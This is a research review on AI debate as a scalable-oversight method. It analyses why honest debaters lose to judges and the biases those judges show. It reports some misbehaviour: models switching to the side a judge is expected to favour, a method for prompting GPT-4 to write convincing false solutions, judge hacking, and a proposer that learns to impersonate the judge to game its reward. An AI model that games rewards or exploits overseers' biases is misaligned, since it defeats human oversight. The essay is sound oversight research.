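In their June post, Elasky and colleagues found that the larger Qwen pair's judge had a recall (the share of solutions it labelled correctly) of 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. They say the judge is "likely just rubber stamping", even though it was instructed to verify the solution itself. Part of the drop must come from difficulty, since critics tend to be wrong on harder problems. The judge and critic also came from the same model family and may share blind spots, in which case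 repeating the debate would repeat the error.

Another test suggests that critics' mistakes limit how accurate judges can be in debate. Elasky and colleagues gave the larger Qwen pair's transcripts to a stronger judge, a copy of the 122B model that had written them. In consultancy, macro-F1 rose from 0.69 with the smaller judge to 0.81 with the stronger one, but in debate it rose only from 0.83 to 0.84. Debate's advantage fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. With the simpler prompt, it fell to 1.9 points, which could be chance. In debate, neither judge scored higher than the critic itself, which scored about 0.86.

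Debate looks even less useful in mathematics. It again beat consultancy for the larger Qwen pair and gpt-oss, but the gpt-oss judge did just as well when shown only the solution (0.750, against 0.746 in debate), and the smaller Qwen pair's judge did better that way (0.625 against 0.575). Part of debate's advantage over consultancy in mathematics therefore arises because one-sided advocacy makes the judge perform worse.

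### When both debaters are wrong

In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported much worse results from a different arrangement called dual debate. Two models each wrote a solution to the same problem and then argued about both solutions. The judge could accept both, one or neither. In dual consultancy, each model defended its solution without replying to the other. In a third condition, the judge saw the two solutions without speeches. The debaters were GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-8B, with smaller models from the same families as judges. The tasks were coding problems from BigCodeBench+, a corrected version of an existing benchmark, and puzzles from ARC-AGI.

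Dual consultancy changed 4.6% of the verdicts the judge gave when shown only the solutions, and dual debate changed 21%. Debate's changes were for the worse 76% of the time. Per hundred verdicts, that is about 16 harmful changes and 5 helpful ones, a net loss of 11 correct verdicts.

The damage was greatest when both solutions were wrong. In coding debates between copies of GPT-5-mini, the judge got 11% of these cases right, compared with 62% in dual consultancy. Elasky and Nakasako suggest that a judge who watches two confident models answer each other's objections assumes that at least one must be right. These debates have no honest debater, so they don't measure how well honest debaters argue, but they do show what happens when sincere debaters are both mistaken. Dual debate also gave the models little reason to expose each other's errors, because each was scored on its own answer. The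 June post gives this as the reason for abandoning the format.

Some of the solutions marked wrong may have been right. In their later paper, Elasky and colleagues attribute the February result to unclear specifications and faulty tests. In one task, the instructions asked for a list of days that included both the start and end dates, which gives ten days for 1 to 10 January, but the test was written for nine. Both debaters produced ten and the judge accepted both solutions, but they failed the test, so the case counts as two mistaken debaters fooling the judge. The February experiments already used a cleaned set of tasks, but a later review changed the instructions or tests of 768 of the benchmark's 1,140 tasks, about twice as many as the first review had flagged.

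Faulty tests can't be the whole explanation. In six of Elasky and Nakasako's eight comparisons, dual debate was significantly less accurate than dual consultancy. Only four of the eight used coding problems, so at least two of the significant losses occurred on ARC-AGI, where a solution is correct only if it matches the answer grid. The weak judges are a more likely cause of those losses. One of them, Qwen3-4B, also failed to benefit from a critic in the later experiments.

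The February experiments also included proposer-critic debates. On the puzzles, the GPT-5 judge was right in 72.6% of debates and 78.0% of consultancies. When the debaters wrote four versions of each speech and submitted the highest-scoring one, the judge was right in 80.1% of debates and 75.0% of consultancies. The solutions stayed the same, so the improvement in debate came entirely from better arguments about them.

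### Arguing against one's own belief

Debaters can also be mistaken in experiments that assign them an answer, because an honest debater may not believe the answer it has to defend. Carro and colleagues tested whether arguing against its own belief makes a debater less persuasive.

The researchers first asked four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) to take a position on 300 moral dilemmas and questions of opinion. They asked each question five times, reworded it, and discarded it if any model's position changed with the wording. That left 145 questions. The models then debated one another, arguing both sides of every question, and Claude 3.5 Haiku picked the winner.

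Carro and colleagues found that all four models were more persuasive when defending their own position. They measured persuasiveness with Elo ratings, which estimate a debater's strength from its wins and losses. The models were also more persuasive on their own side in consultancies. But when GPT-5-chat compared individual arguments without being told what the models believed, it rated those against a model's belief as clearer and more relevant. Those arguments also cited more evidence and attacked the opponent more.

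Carro and colleagues suggest that lying takes effort and so produces more elaborate arguments. A simpler explanation for why the better arguments lost is that the judge, Haiku, already agreed with the debaters' beliefs. The models' moral views overlapped a great deal; for instance, they all put obeying the law above keeping a promise. If Haiku shared those views, a debater defending its own belief was usually defending Haiku's as well. On average, Haiku picked the same side of a question in 84.5% of its verdicts, whichever models were debating, and Carro and colleagues attribute this largely to its prior beliefs.

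The experiment therefore gives only weak evidence that debaters are weaker when they do not believe the position they argue for. Because these questions have no correct answers, the experiment cannot show how often the correct side loses as a result.

A failed experiment gives better evidence of a handicap. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes a project in which people who couldn't program decided what a piece of code would output, with help from language models arguing for the right or the wrong answer. The researchers gave up mainly because they couldn't get GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus to argue competently for wrong answers to easy questions.

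Here the dishonest debater had the handicap of arguing against its belief, as it usually will when models know the answer. If both debaters are copies of a model that believes the correct answer to a share *k* of the questions, the dishonest debater argues against its belief in a share *k* of debates and the honest debater does so in the remaining 1 − *k*. Gemini 1.5 Pro chose the correct side 88% of the time with a hidden text and 84% without one, so the honest debater would argue against its belief in 12% and 16% of those debates, respectively.

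Models allowed to choose their side don't always defend what they believe. Before some debates and consultancies, Carro and colleagues asked a model which position it wanted to argue and described a judge likely to disagree with the model's own view. The models often switched to the judge's side, but rarely did so when they weren't told about the judge. If the same happened on factual questions, a model that knew the right answer might abandon it before the debate began because it expected the judge to prefer the wrong one.

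### Changing a correct answer during discussion

Models also give up correct answers after other models disagree. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, put GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B into groups of three, some made up of copies of one model. Each model answered a question, then had two chances to read the others' answers and reasoning and revise its own answer. The group's final answer was the majority vote.

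Discussion lowered average accuracy on common-sense questions in all ten groups of models, though some of the drops were within the margin of error. On a broad test of academic knowledge, it lowered accuracy in seven groups, and the worst affected group, one Llama and two Mistrals, fell from 40% to 28%. In school mathematics, six groups improved and four got worse. More models switched from correct to incorrect answers than the reverse. A model was most likely to give up a correct answer when nobody else in the group shared it. Telling the models that they would earn a payoff only for correct answers didn't reliably help, and often made switches from correct to incorrect more common.

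Some researchers call this kind of discussion "multi-agent debate", but it has no judge, and nobody has to keep defending a position. In the judged debates described here, a debater can't change sides once the debate has begun, so a correct answer keeps its defender even if the debater stops believing it. The closest parallel occurs in proposer-critic debate, when a critic reads a wrong solution, adopts its reasoning and endorses it. Because the critic sees the solution before giving an opinion, the experiments can't show whether it would have found the right answer alone.

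## How judges turn an honest debater's small mistake into a loss

An honest debater who knows the right answer will still sometimes get a detail wrong, and whether that loses the debate depends on the judge's reaction. Irving and colleagues propose telling judges to punish any misleading statement that the opponent exposes, even if the verdict then leaves the original question unanswered. Debates can stay short only because each debater must defend whichever point the opponent attacks, and losing that point means losing the debate.

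The rule also forbids debaters from changing their answers. In the holiday debate, Alice would lose if she switched from Alaska to Hawaii after hearing Bob's case for Bali, even if Hawaii were the best of the three. Irving and colleagues make an exception for cases built from many weak pieces of evidence. Debaters would state their confidence in each piece, and an opponent could attack a weak piece only if the debater had overstated that confidence. They worried that judges would be too lenient and keep believing a debater's most moving point after the opponent had shown that a lesser one was misleading.

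Michael and colleagues dropped the rule because honest debaters make mistakes and because a judge who can't see the story often can't tell whether anyone has lied. They also wanted to see what norms judges would develop on their own. The judges developed a norm close to the original rule. They usually voted strongly against a debater caught in an obvious lie, though nobody had told them to punish lies heavily.

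### Two honest debaters caught out

Reviewers tagged 8% of the lost human debates, or about two, as ones in which the honest debater was caught saying something false. Two published transcripts show how such a loss can happen.

One debate was about the title of a story called "Jupiter's Joke". The correct answer was that a court sends the hero, Casey, to face scorpion people on Jupiter who prove less deadly than he feared. The dishonest debater claimed that the scorpions were tricking Casey to steal his emeralds and hold him to ransom. The honest debater mistakenly wrote that the emeralds were already on Jupiter. The dishonest debater then quoted a passage showing that a thief had hidden them on Mars and that Casey was bringing them to Jupiter. The honest debater admitted reading too quickly and explained that the emeralds were only a bargaining chip.

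In the round where the honest debater first admitted its mistake about where the emeralds started out, the judge's probability for the correct answer rose from 35% to 50%. The judge then asked the debater to explain the "lie", the debater admitted the mistake again, and the probability fell to 10%. The judge, who had earlier suspected the same debater of misusing a quotation, called this the second flat-out lie and said it was reason enough to vote for the other side. The judge also complained that neither debater had shown what the joke was. The judge gave the honest debater's mistake more weight than the dishonest debater's concession that the story gave no direct evidence of a ransom plot, which was the core of its answer.

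In the other debate, about "Stalemate in Space", the honest debater lied on purpose. The question was whether Perat, who can read minds, trusted Evelyn because she had fooled him (the correct answer) or manipulated her after probing her true thoughts. The honest debater began well by quoting a passage in which Perat takes Evelyn at face value because of her false memories. The opponent then cited a scene in which Evelyn shoots her own father, and argued that Perat had made her do it. The honest debater falsely replied that another woman had fired the shot.

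The lie may have helped at first. After that speech, which also explained the false memories properly, the judge's probability for the correct answer rose from 35% to 75%. The opponent then argued that only Perat and Evelyn had been on the balcony, and the honest debater defended the lie with a quotation from a later scene. The probability fell to 33% and finally to 1%. The debater deserves most of the blame, but the judge had also complained that nothing showed Perat being fooled, although the opening quotation did, and in the end based the verdict on who shot the father, which wasn't the question.

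A debater can still win after the opponent exposes a false claim. In a debate about two doctors on an alien planet, the debater whose answer was marked correct in the answer key claimed that the doctors had no specialties and divided their work equally. The opponent quoted a passage showing that one practised medicine and the other surgery. The judge still sided with the first debater, at 60%, because the opponent couldn't support its own answer, "blood" and "brain". The question was faulty because neither option was right. Even so, the first debater would have lost under the original rule once the false claim was exposed. Nobody has counted how often debaters win after such an exposure.

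### How much an exposed falsehood should count

Let $e_H$ be the probability that the opponent exposes a falsehood by the honest debater, and $e_D$ the same probability for the dishonest one. If the two are independent and the judge sees exactly one debater exposed, the probability that this is the dishonest debater is

$$\frac{e_D(1-e_H)}{e_D(1-e_H)+e_H(1-e_D)}$$

Suppose dishonest debaters are caught out half the time ($e_D$ = 0.5). If honest debaters are seldom caught out ($e_H$ = 0.1), then in debates where exactly one debater is caught out, that debater is dishonest 90% of the time. If honest debaters are careless ($e_H$ = 0.3), this falls to 70%, and a judge who always votes against the debater who was caught out gets 30% of these debates wrong.

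The effect of a mistake also depends on the rest of the debate. A judge who was 80% sure of the honest debater before the mistake was exposed should drop to 31% with careful debaters but only to 63% with careless ones, so the mistake should reverse the verdict only when debaters are careful. This fits what Michael and colleagues expect, which is that punishing exposed lies will become more useful as debaters improve. But the calculation treats all falsehoods alike, and a false claim about the central issue should count for more than one about where some emeralds were.

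If verdicts are used to train models, lenient ones give debaters less reason to avoid falsehoods. But harsh ones can teach debaters to say too little, because every extra claim gives the opponent another target. Honest human debaters already lost far more often after leaving out evidence (46% of lost debates) than after an exposed falsehood (8%). A harsh penalty for falsehoods might reduce them but lead debaters to leave out even more evidence.

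### Losing without a mistake

Judges also reject cases that have nothing wrong with them. One question asked what readers of a story understand, by the end, about its opening scene, in which the narrator, Robert, has just killed a man. The correct answer was that Robert is torn between logic and emotion. The honest debater quoted his feeling of emptiness and the tear on his cheek, both from that scene. The judge stopped after one round, 70% confident in the wrong answer, and objected that the honest debater relied on early information. The question was about the opening scene, so early information was the right evidence to use. Michael and colleagues also mention dishonest debaters who persuaded the judge that an honest opponent had lied.

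To separate these losses from those that mistakes cause, let *m* be the share of debates in which the honest debater makes a mistake, $\ell_1$ the loss rate in those debates and $\ell_0$ the loss rate in the others. Then

$$\text{loss rate} = m\,\ell_1 + (1-m)\,\ell_0$$

The honest-error rate is $m\,\ell_1$, but some of those debates would have been lost anyway. If debates with mistakes are otherwise no harder than the rest, mistakes cause the loss in only $m(\ell_1-\ell_0)$ of all debates. Suppose the honest debater makes a mistake in 20% of debates ($m$), and loses 40% of the debates with a mistake ($\ell_1$) and 10% of those without one ($\ell_0$). The honest debater then loses 16% of all debates. Debates lost with a mistake present make up 8% of the total, and debates lost because of the mistake make up 6%. If a more forgiving judge lowers $\ell_1$ to 20%, the honest debater loses 12%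 of all debates and mistakes cause the loss in only 2%, although the debaters argue no better than before.

An experiment by Irving and colleagues came close to removing the honest debater's mistakes. Two programs saw a handwritten digit, each claimed it was a different number, and they took turns revealing pixels to a judge, a neural network that couldn't see the rest of the image. Neither could lie about a pixel. Each chose its moves by simulating thousands of continuations, with full access to the judge, so the honest program should rarely have played badly. Against the most effective of nine possible lies, it still lost 11.1% of games with six pixels and 14.8% with four.

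When the judge saw six random pixels, its errors were scattered fairly widely across the digits, but in the debates the successful lies were concentrated on 8 and 9. It was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect the cause was a rule that let players reveal only pixels with ink in them. The honest program could not show the judge an empty spot where an 8 would have had a stroke.

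### When fact-checking makes the judge worse

In a small experiment in 2026, allowing judges a few fact checks made them less accurate, even though checking facts seems an obvious way to protect honest debaters.

The experimenter had Claude Opus 4.6 write page-long descriptions of three imaginary continents and prepared 106 questions about them, each requiring several facts. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B read the relevant description and debated for three rounds, one arguing for the correct answer and the other for the incorrect one. The judge, either the same model or the much smaller Llama 3 8B, saw only the transcript. It could submit assertions from the debate to an "oracle", another copy of the 70B model, which checked whether the description supported them. The oracle could answer only "yes", "no" (if the description contradicted the assertion) or "not addressed". The experimenter varied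 the number of checks and ran three debates per question, producing 318 transcripts.

| Checks allowed | Correct side lost, 70B judge | Correct side lost, 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 (39 debates only) | 0% | – |

A single check raised the 70B judge's wrong verdicts from 6 to 28, an increase that is very unlikely to be due to chance. The 8B judge's increase with one check is within the noise. The perfect score with 20 checks is weak evidence of any effect, because even at the unchecked rate the judge would have made fewer than one error in 39 debates on average.

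The experimenter then read the debates that a judge had decided correctly without checks and wrongly with them. In about 60% of these cases with the 70B judge, the judge had checked a true or roughly true statement by the honest debater, and the oracle had marked it false. For example, the judge asked whether the text stated that a government had paid a penalty of 200 units of iron "without dispute". The text mentioned the payment but didn't say whether anyone disputed it. The oracle should have answered "not addressed", but it answered "no". The honest debater had at worst added two unsupported words, but the judge counted the answer against the debater's whole case.

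With the 8B judge, the honest debater made no mistake in about 80% of the cases. The judge checked a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater, the oracle confirmed it, and the judge concluded that the dishonest debater had the better argument. For example, one question was whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened an alliance's economy. Both debaters agreed that the blockade had forced the alliance to start smelting iron, so confirming this wouldn't help settle the question.

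A confirmed statement is weak evidence of honesty because dishonest debaters also say many true things. Suppose 95% of an honest debater's statements and 80% of a dishonest one's are true. If the check is perfect, a pass raises the probability that the speaker is honest only from 50% to 54%, while a failure lowers it to 20%. If the check wrongly fails 15% of true statements, a failure lowers it only to 38%. A judge that treats either result as decisive will make errors that it wouldn't have made without the check.

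The experimenter suspects that the oracle's false alarms come from a flaw in the experiment's design rather than a real weakness of debate. The penalty example supports this, since the oracle departed from its instructions. Irrelevant truths also misled the 70B judge much less often than they misled the 8B judge. But people also misread fact-checks and trust speakers for saying true but irrelevant things, so either problem could persist with a more capable judge.

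### Judges who start with a false belief

Judges of debates about invented worlds and unfamiliar stories start with little or no opinion, but in other debates a judge may already believe something false. Irving and colleagues point out that an honest argument may rest on a premise that both debaters accept but the judge doesn't. The opponent has no reason to dispute the premise, so the honest debater may never learn that it needed defending.

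*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* describes an experiment in which about half the judges started with a false belief. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated true and false statements about ten scientific and technical topics. A judge who thinks supersonic aircraft never existed, for example, is likely to accept the false statement that US policy in the 1970s concerned exploratory research, when it restricted an existing market. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words and didn't know what the judge believed.

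Among human judges, who each read a single debate, the share choosing the true statement rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it (p = 0.028). The correct side still lost about 42% of the final judgements. In consultancy, the share fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, which could be chance. The debate percentages match 38 and then 53 correct answers from 92 people, which puts the margin of error on the final figure at about 10 points. Debate clearly made these judges more accurate than they were beforehand, but with that margin of error, their final accuracy may be no better than chance.

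The researchers didn't tag debaters' mistakes, so it's unclear whether the debater or the judge was at fault in these losses. The honest-error rate could be anything from zero to 42%. The researchers also wrote the statements without having experts check them, so faulty statements may have caused some of the losses.

Language models judged debates from the same set, and their results show more clearly how much the judge and the debater each contributed to the losses. In the last two rows of the table, the judge's instructions gave it a general belief about the topic.

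| Judge | Wrong before the debate | Wrong after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 15.2% | 9.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7.1% | 4.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.2% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o | 13.6% | 15.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.7% | 21.1% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 27.7% | 52.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, given a true belief | 8.6% | 6.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, given a false belief | 86.9% | 91.9% |

Only the improvement for GPT-5.2 (p = 0.044) and the decline for Gemma (p < 0.01) are statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, but this drop could be due to chance (p = 0.068).

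The two versions of Claude Sonnet 4 with assigned beliefs judged the same debates, but the honest debater lost 7% of the time with one and 92% with the other. The debater's mistakes can't explain that gap, because both judges saw the same ones. Part of the gap may come from the judges following their instructions, which told them to answer from the assigned point of view but also to change their minds if the debate gave strong reasons.

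GPT-5.2 chose the true statement 85% of the time before reading the debate, so it may have based many of its later verdicts on what it already knew. Low loss rates therefore don't prove that the honest debater argued well. The researchers suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge new information, and less when it has to overturn an existing belief.

### Errors an opponent can exploit

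The loss rate doesn't show whether a judge's errors are random or follow a pattern. If a judge rejects one sound case in ten at random, telling the truth remains the better strategy. If the rejected cases share a recognisable feature, a dishonest debater can look for that feature or create it, as the lying program did by claiming 8s and 9s. Researchers call this judge hacking. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* cites Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026), who show that systematic judge errors could let dishonest debaters win and think diverse juries may reduce that risk.

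Tests outside debate suggest that language-model judges make systematic errors. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports tests on LLMBar, a benchmark in which models decide which of two responses follows an instruction better. The small Qwen3-1.7B reversed 32% of its verdicts when the responses swapped places, compared with 12% to 15% for the stronger MiniMax models. Bias towards longer responses, measured by adding harmless padding, was 55% for the small model and about 13% for the stronger ones. Biases like these could make an honest debater lose because it spoke in the wrong position or wrote less than its opponent.

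Copies of the same model also tended to err on the same items. The correlation between their errors was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means the copies always err together. Asking the same model again will therefore rarely reverse its rejection of a sound case.

*SLMJury* (2026) tested model judges on single answers and attributes 60% to 65% of the errors made by its three best judges (Phi-4, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B) to accepting incorrect answers, and the rest to rejecting correct ones. In competition mathematics, the judges sometimes rejected solutions with unusual notation or a non-standard derivation, although algebra software marked the answers correct. A debater could avoid such a loss by writing in the style the judge expects, so a reviewer might tag the loss as the debater's mistake even though the mathematics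 was right.

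## Whether stronger or trained debaters make fewer losing mistakes

Many of the mistakes that make honest debaters lose look fixable. Khan and colleagues reviewed the debates that human judges got wrong and found that the honest debater had chosen poor quotations in 67% of them. A more capable model should choose better ones. But it will also argue better for wrong answers, because it will find more plausible misleading passages and explain away damaging ones more smoothly. Honest debaters will therefore lose less often only if they improve faster than dishonest ones.

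### Rating the two sides separately

Khan and colleagues measured this gap in a tournament. They gave each debater two Elo ratings, one for debates in which it defended the correct answer ($E^C$) and one for debates in which it defended the incorrect answer ($E^I$). The probability that debater 1 wins when it defends the correct answer against debater 2 is

$$\omega_C = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E^I_2 - E^C_1)/400}}$$

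If the two debaters are copies of one model, the loss rate of the correct side is therefore

$$1 - \omega_C = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{\Delta/400}}, \qquad \Delta = E^C - E^I$$

How often the honest debater loses depends only on the difference between its rating and the dishonest debater's. If a model gains 200 points on both sides, it becomes far more persuasive, but its honest copy loses exactly as often as before. The honest debater loses half its debates when the ratings are equal, 24% when its rating is 200 points higher, 9% at 400 points, and 1% at 800. Once losses are rare, each further halving takes roughly 120 more points.

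The tournament had 20 debaters, built from four language models. Some used best-of-N sampling, which means writing N drafts and submitting the one a preference model rates most persuasive. Some rewrote their drafts after another model criticised them, and some did both. Each debater met four others on 291 questions about stories that the judge, GPT-4-Turbo, couldn't read. Debaters had higher ratings when they defended the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for those with higher overall ratings. The advantage also appeared with other judges.

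Khan and colleagues then had each debater argue against a copy of itself on 400 new questions. The judge was more accurate when the debaters had higher ratings. Computing an overall rating doesn't require an answer key, so developers could in principle get more accurate verdicts by making debaters more persuasive, without knowing which answers are true. Khan and colleagues call this weak evidence for the theoretical claim that optimal debate reveals the truth.

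The honest side's larger gain is surprising. Drafts for the wrong answer varied more in how persuasive they were, so picking the best of many drafts should have helped the dishonest side more, as it did in consultancy. A likely explanation is that stronger debaters were better at finding real passages, which helps the side that the story supports. They used more and longer genuine quotations, while weaker debaters more often invented or repeated quotations. The judge also became much more accurate when debaters could submit only quotations, and less accurate when they could submit only arguments.

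If that is the reason, the advantage may not carry over to questions without a source text to quote. A follow-up experiment tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, in debates where nobody had hidden information and debaters could gain an advantage only by reasoning better. More persuasive debaters didn't make judges more accurate. Debaters also earned higher ratings from judges that resembled them, so the ratings partly reflected something other than argument quality.

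Even in debates about stories, some of the improvement came from matching the judge's preferences. GPT-4-Turbo normally both chose the best draft and judged the debate. When Khan and colleagues had a different model, GPT-4-Base, choose the drafts, GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts were less accurate and improved less reliably as the number of drafts grew. GPT-4-Turbo debaters were also no more persuasive with 32 drafts than with 16.

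### Weaker debaters and longer debates

Human judges also did worse with weak debaters. Khan and colleagues collected 519 human judgements of debates and consultancies generated by two weaker models, a version of Claude 2.1 rated 79 and a version of GPT-3.5 rated −60. The strongest GPT-4-Turbo debater was rated 141. Judges of the weaker models' debates were clearly less accurate than judges in any of the experiments with GPT-4 models, where people judging finished transcripts were right 86% to 92% of the time.

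But the two weak models produced almost the same accuracy, although their ratings were 139 points apart, more than twice the gap between Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo. Ratings from language-model judges are therefore a poor predictor of how well people will judge a debate. The questions also differed between experiments, so small differences in accuracy are hard to interpret.

In these results, the correct side lost less often as debaters improved, but that doesn't mean honest debaters made fewer mistakes. The review that produced the 67% figure covered only the most heavily optimised debaters, so there is no comparable figure for weak ones. Honest debaters could have made as many mistakes at every level while their opponents became worse at defending false answers against competent criticism.

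Khan and colleagues tried debates of up to six rounds and found no benefit from the added length, even though more rounds give an honest debater who has left out the best quotation another chance to use it. GPT-4-Turbo was about as accurate after six rounds as after one or two, and GPT-3.5-Turbo became significantly less accurate after the second. They infer that dishonest debaters grow more persuasive as a debate continues, and they blame the honest side's poor choice of quotations.

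Their own ratings of individual drafts suggest the opposite. The model that chose between drafts found the honest debater's more convincing with each round and the dishonest debater's less so. However, it rated each draft against a placeholder reply, never a real one. Later honest speeches may well have been better on their own without helping a judge who had to weigh them against real replies in a longer transcript.

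### When the dishonest debater gives up

Honest debaters' measured loss rates may also be too low, because companies train most chat models to be honest, and such models often concede when they have to defend a wrong answer. Khan and colleagues call this self-defeating behaviour. It was a serious problem on questions about academic subjects, where debaters would admit the error in their own argument, and no change to the instructions fixed it.

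The stories were used partly to avoid this problem, since a long story usually gives the model some apparent evidence for a tempting wrong answer. Concessions still happened, and rewording a small part of the consultant's instructions caused them on an extra 3% of questions. For this reason, Khan and colleagues warn against judging a protocol by accuracy alone. If the dishonest model conceded every time, the judge would always be right, but the protocol would be useless for a question whose answer nobody knew.

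Suppose the dishonest debater concedes in a share *s* of debates and the honest debater wins all of these. If the measured loss rate is *L*, the loss rate in the debates that the dishonest side actually contests is

$$L_{\text{contested}} = \frac{L}{1-s}$$

If the measured loss rate is 12%, the loss rate in contested debates is 15% when the opponent concedes a fifth of the time and 24% when it concedes half the time. Opponents probably concede most readily on easy questions, which they would usually have lost anyway. The loss rate against an opponent that never concedes should therefore lie between the measured rate and the rate in contested debates.

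A small project in 2024 used abstract algebra questions to try to find out whether truth keeps its advantage when debaters are willing to deceive. By default, GPT-4 conceded that its assigned answer was wrong, even when instructed to stick to it. The project then had GPT-4 build the false argument in steps. GPT-4 first solved the problem, then listed mistakes that could lead to the wrong answer, chose one, and wrote out the faulty solution as a confident student would. This almost eliminated concessions.

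The project never ran full debates with these improved dishonest debaters, so it didn't measure how often they would beat an honest opponent. The method also requires telling the model which answer is wrong. Khan and colleagues advise against giving the two sides different instructions, partly because the judge might detect the difference and partly because writing such instructions requires knowing the correct answer, which isn't available in real oversight.

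### The payoff of telling the truth

Training can teach honesty only if defending true answers pays better, on the whole, than defending false ones. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, propose measuring this directly with what they call the agent score difference:

$$\text{ASD} = \log p_{\text{true}} - \log p_{\text{false}}$$

$p_{\text{true}}$ is the probability that the judge gives the true answer after an AI has argued for it, and $p_{\text{false}}$ is the probability that the judge gives the false answer after the same AI has argued for the false one. The score is $\ln p_{\text{true}} - \ln p_{\text{false}}$, so probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6 give a score of about 0.29. In consultancy, both probabilities can be high because they come from separate conversations. In a debate between identical models that speak simultaneously,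 the judge sees the same transcript either way, so $p_{\text{false}} = 1 - p_{\text{true}}$ and the score is the log-odds of the true answer. Khan and colleagues' Elo difference is also a log-odds, but it is on another scale and is calculated from wins instead of the judge's probabilities.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried the measure on 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and five debater set-ups based on Claude 3.5 and DeepSeek-V3. Some debaters had a calculator, but the judge did not. The true answer had a larger advantage in debate than in any other protocol they tested, and that advantage grew with the debaters' skill. In consultancy, the advantage was smaller than when the judge answered alone, and it did not clearly grow with skill. Adding turns to a debate made no significant difference.

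The experiment was small, and the "lying" debaters were ordinary models following an instruction to defend a false answer. Honesty can also do better on average while lying does better on some questions. For example, if the difference is +1 on 90 questions and −1 on the other 10, the average is +0.8, but a debater that could recognise those 10 would do best by lying on them.

### Training debaters to win

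All of these experiments used existing models. Training a model to win might change the gap between the two sides, since the model can learn both to find better evidence and to exploit the judge. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes an early attempt to train Claude for one-round debate with reinforcement learning. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) report in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* that this training didn't significantly improve the judge's accuracy.

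Arnesen and colleagues got a better result with a smaller model, Llama 3 8B. They first trained it on existing debates, then had it debate copies of itself about science-fiction stories. At each turn, the model wrote two alternative speeches for the same side, and the debate continued separately from each. A version of GPT-4-Turbo that they had trained on human verdicts judged every completed debate, which let them measure its average confidence in that side after each speech. The training data covered both sides of 1,252 questions, so the model practised defending false answers as much as true ones.

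They trained it with a variant of direct preference optimisation, a method that makes a model more likely to produce the better of two outputs. The standard method records only which output is better. The variant also uses how much better it is. If the judge's confidence after the two speeches is $C_0$ and $C_1$, the model should prefer the first with probability

$$P(y_0 \succ y_1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\gamma(C_0 - C_1)}}$$

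where $\gamma$ was 7 for debate. Confidence of 80% against 60% gives a preference of 80%, but 61% against 60% gives only 52%, so the model learns little from trivial differences.

Training raised the model's estimated win rate against other versions of itself from 31% to 67%. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points on 433 test questions (p < 10⁻⁶). Consultants trained in a similar way also became more persuasive, but their training didn't make the judge more accurate.

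The win rates average over both sides of each question, so they don't show separately how much the honest and dishonest debaters improved. The net effect was a 4-point rise in accuracy, so most of the improvement in skill must have helped both sides and cancelled out.

Training changed how the debater used quotations, which is relevant to the most common mistake honest debaters make. Its speeches contained 96% more quoted words after training, while the trained consultant appeared to quote less and repeated its first speech for 98% of the quotations in its second. The debater's gains also carried over to GPT-4o, a judge it hadn't trained with, much better than the consultant's did.

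Debaters' replies to each other did little to improve the judge's accuracy. Across all stages of training, the judge was right in 77% of debates and in 75% of cases where it read two consultants' speeches side by side. It was also as accurate in one-round debates, which leave no room for replies, as in two-round ones. Either the models were poor at refuting each other or the judge ignored their refutations. In both cases, if training made debaters better at answering an opponent's best point, the improvement didn't affect verdicts.

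Arnesen and colleagues also asked an early version of the debater which answer it would rather defend. It chose the correct answer on 66% of the questions, and the honest side lost 17.5% of the debates on those questions. On the rest, the honest side lost 34.3%. Accuracy rose with debater skill in both groups, but an honest debater was still about twice as likely to lose when the model would have chosen the other side.

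### Training a critic that cannot agree

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, Google DeepMind, August 2026) reports a larger test. RLAIF is reinforcement learning in which an AI judge supplies the rewards, and reward hacking means learning to exploit the judge's errors instead of doing the task better. One Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model learned both to solve competition mathematics problems as a proposer and to attack the solutions as a critic. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged each exchange eight times. Each role's reward was the share of verdicts in its favour, so if six favoured the proposer, it received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The critic therefore gained nothing by agreeing with a correct solution.

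Kenton, Janzer and colleagues mainly measure how often the proposer solves the problem, not how often the judge picks the right side. Without a critic, the proposer learned to impersonate the judge or the critic in its solutions, and its reward kept rising after its accuracy started falling. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6% and stayed near its peak. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the true answers. The researchers caution that the difference between the peaks is less certain than their statistics suggest, because they treated repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

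The critic seemed to stop improving about a quarter of the way through training and the proposer at about 40%, when accuracy also levelled off. This doesn't fit the idea that more training steadily removes honest debaters' mistakes, although the researchers don't know why the plateau occurred.

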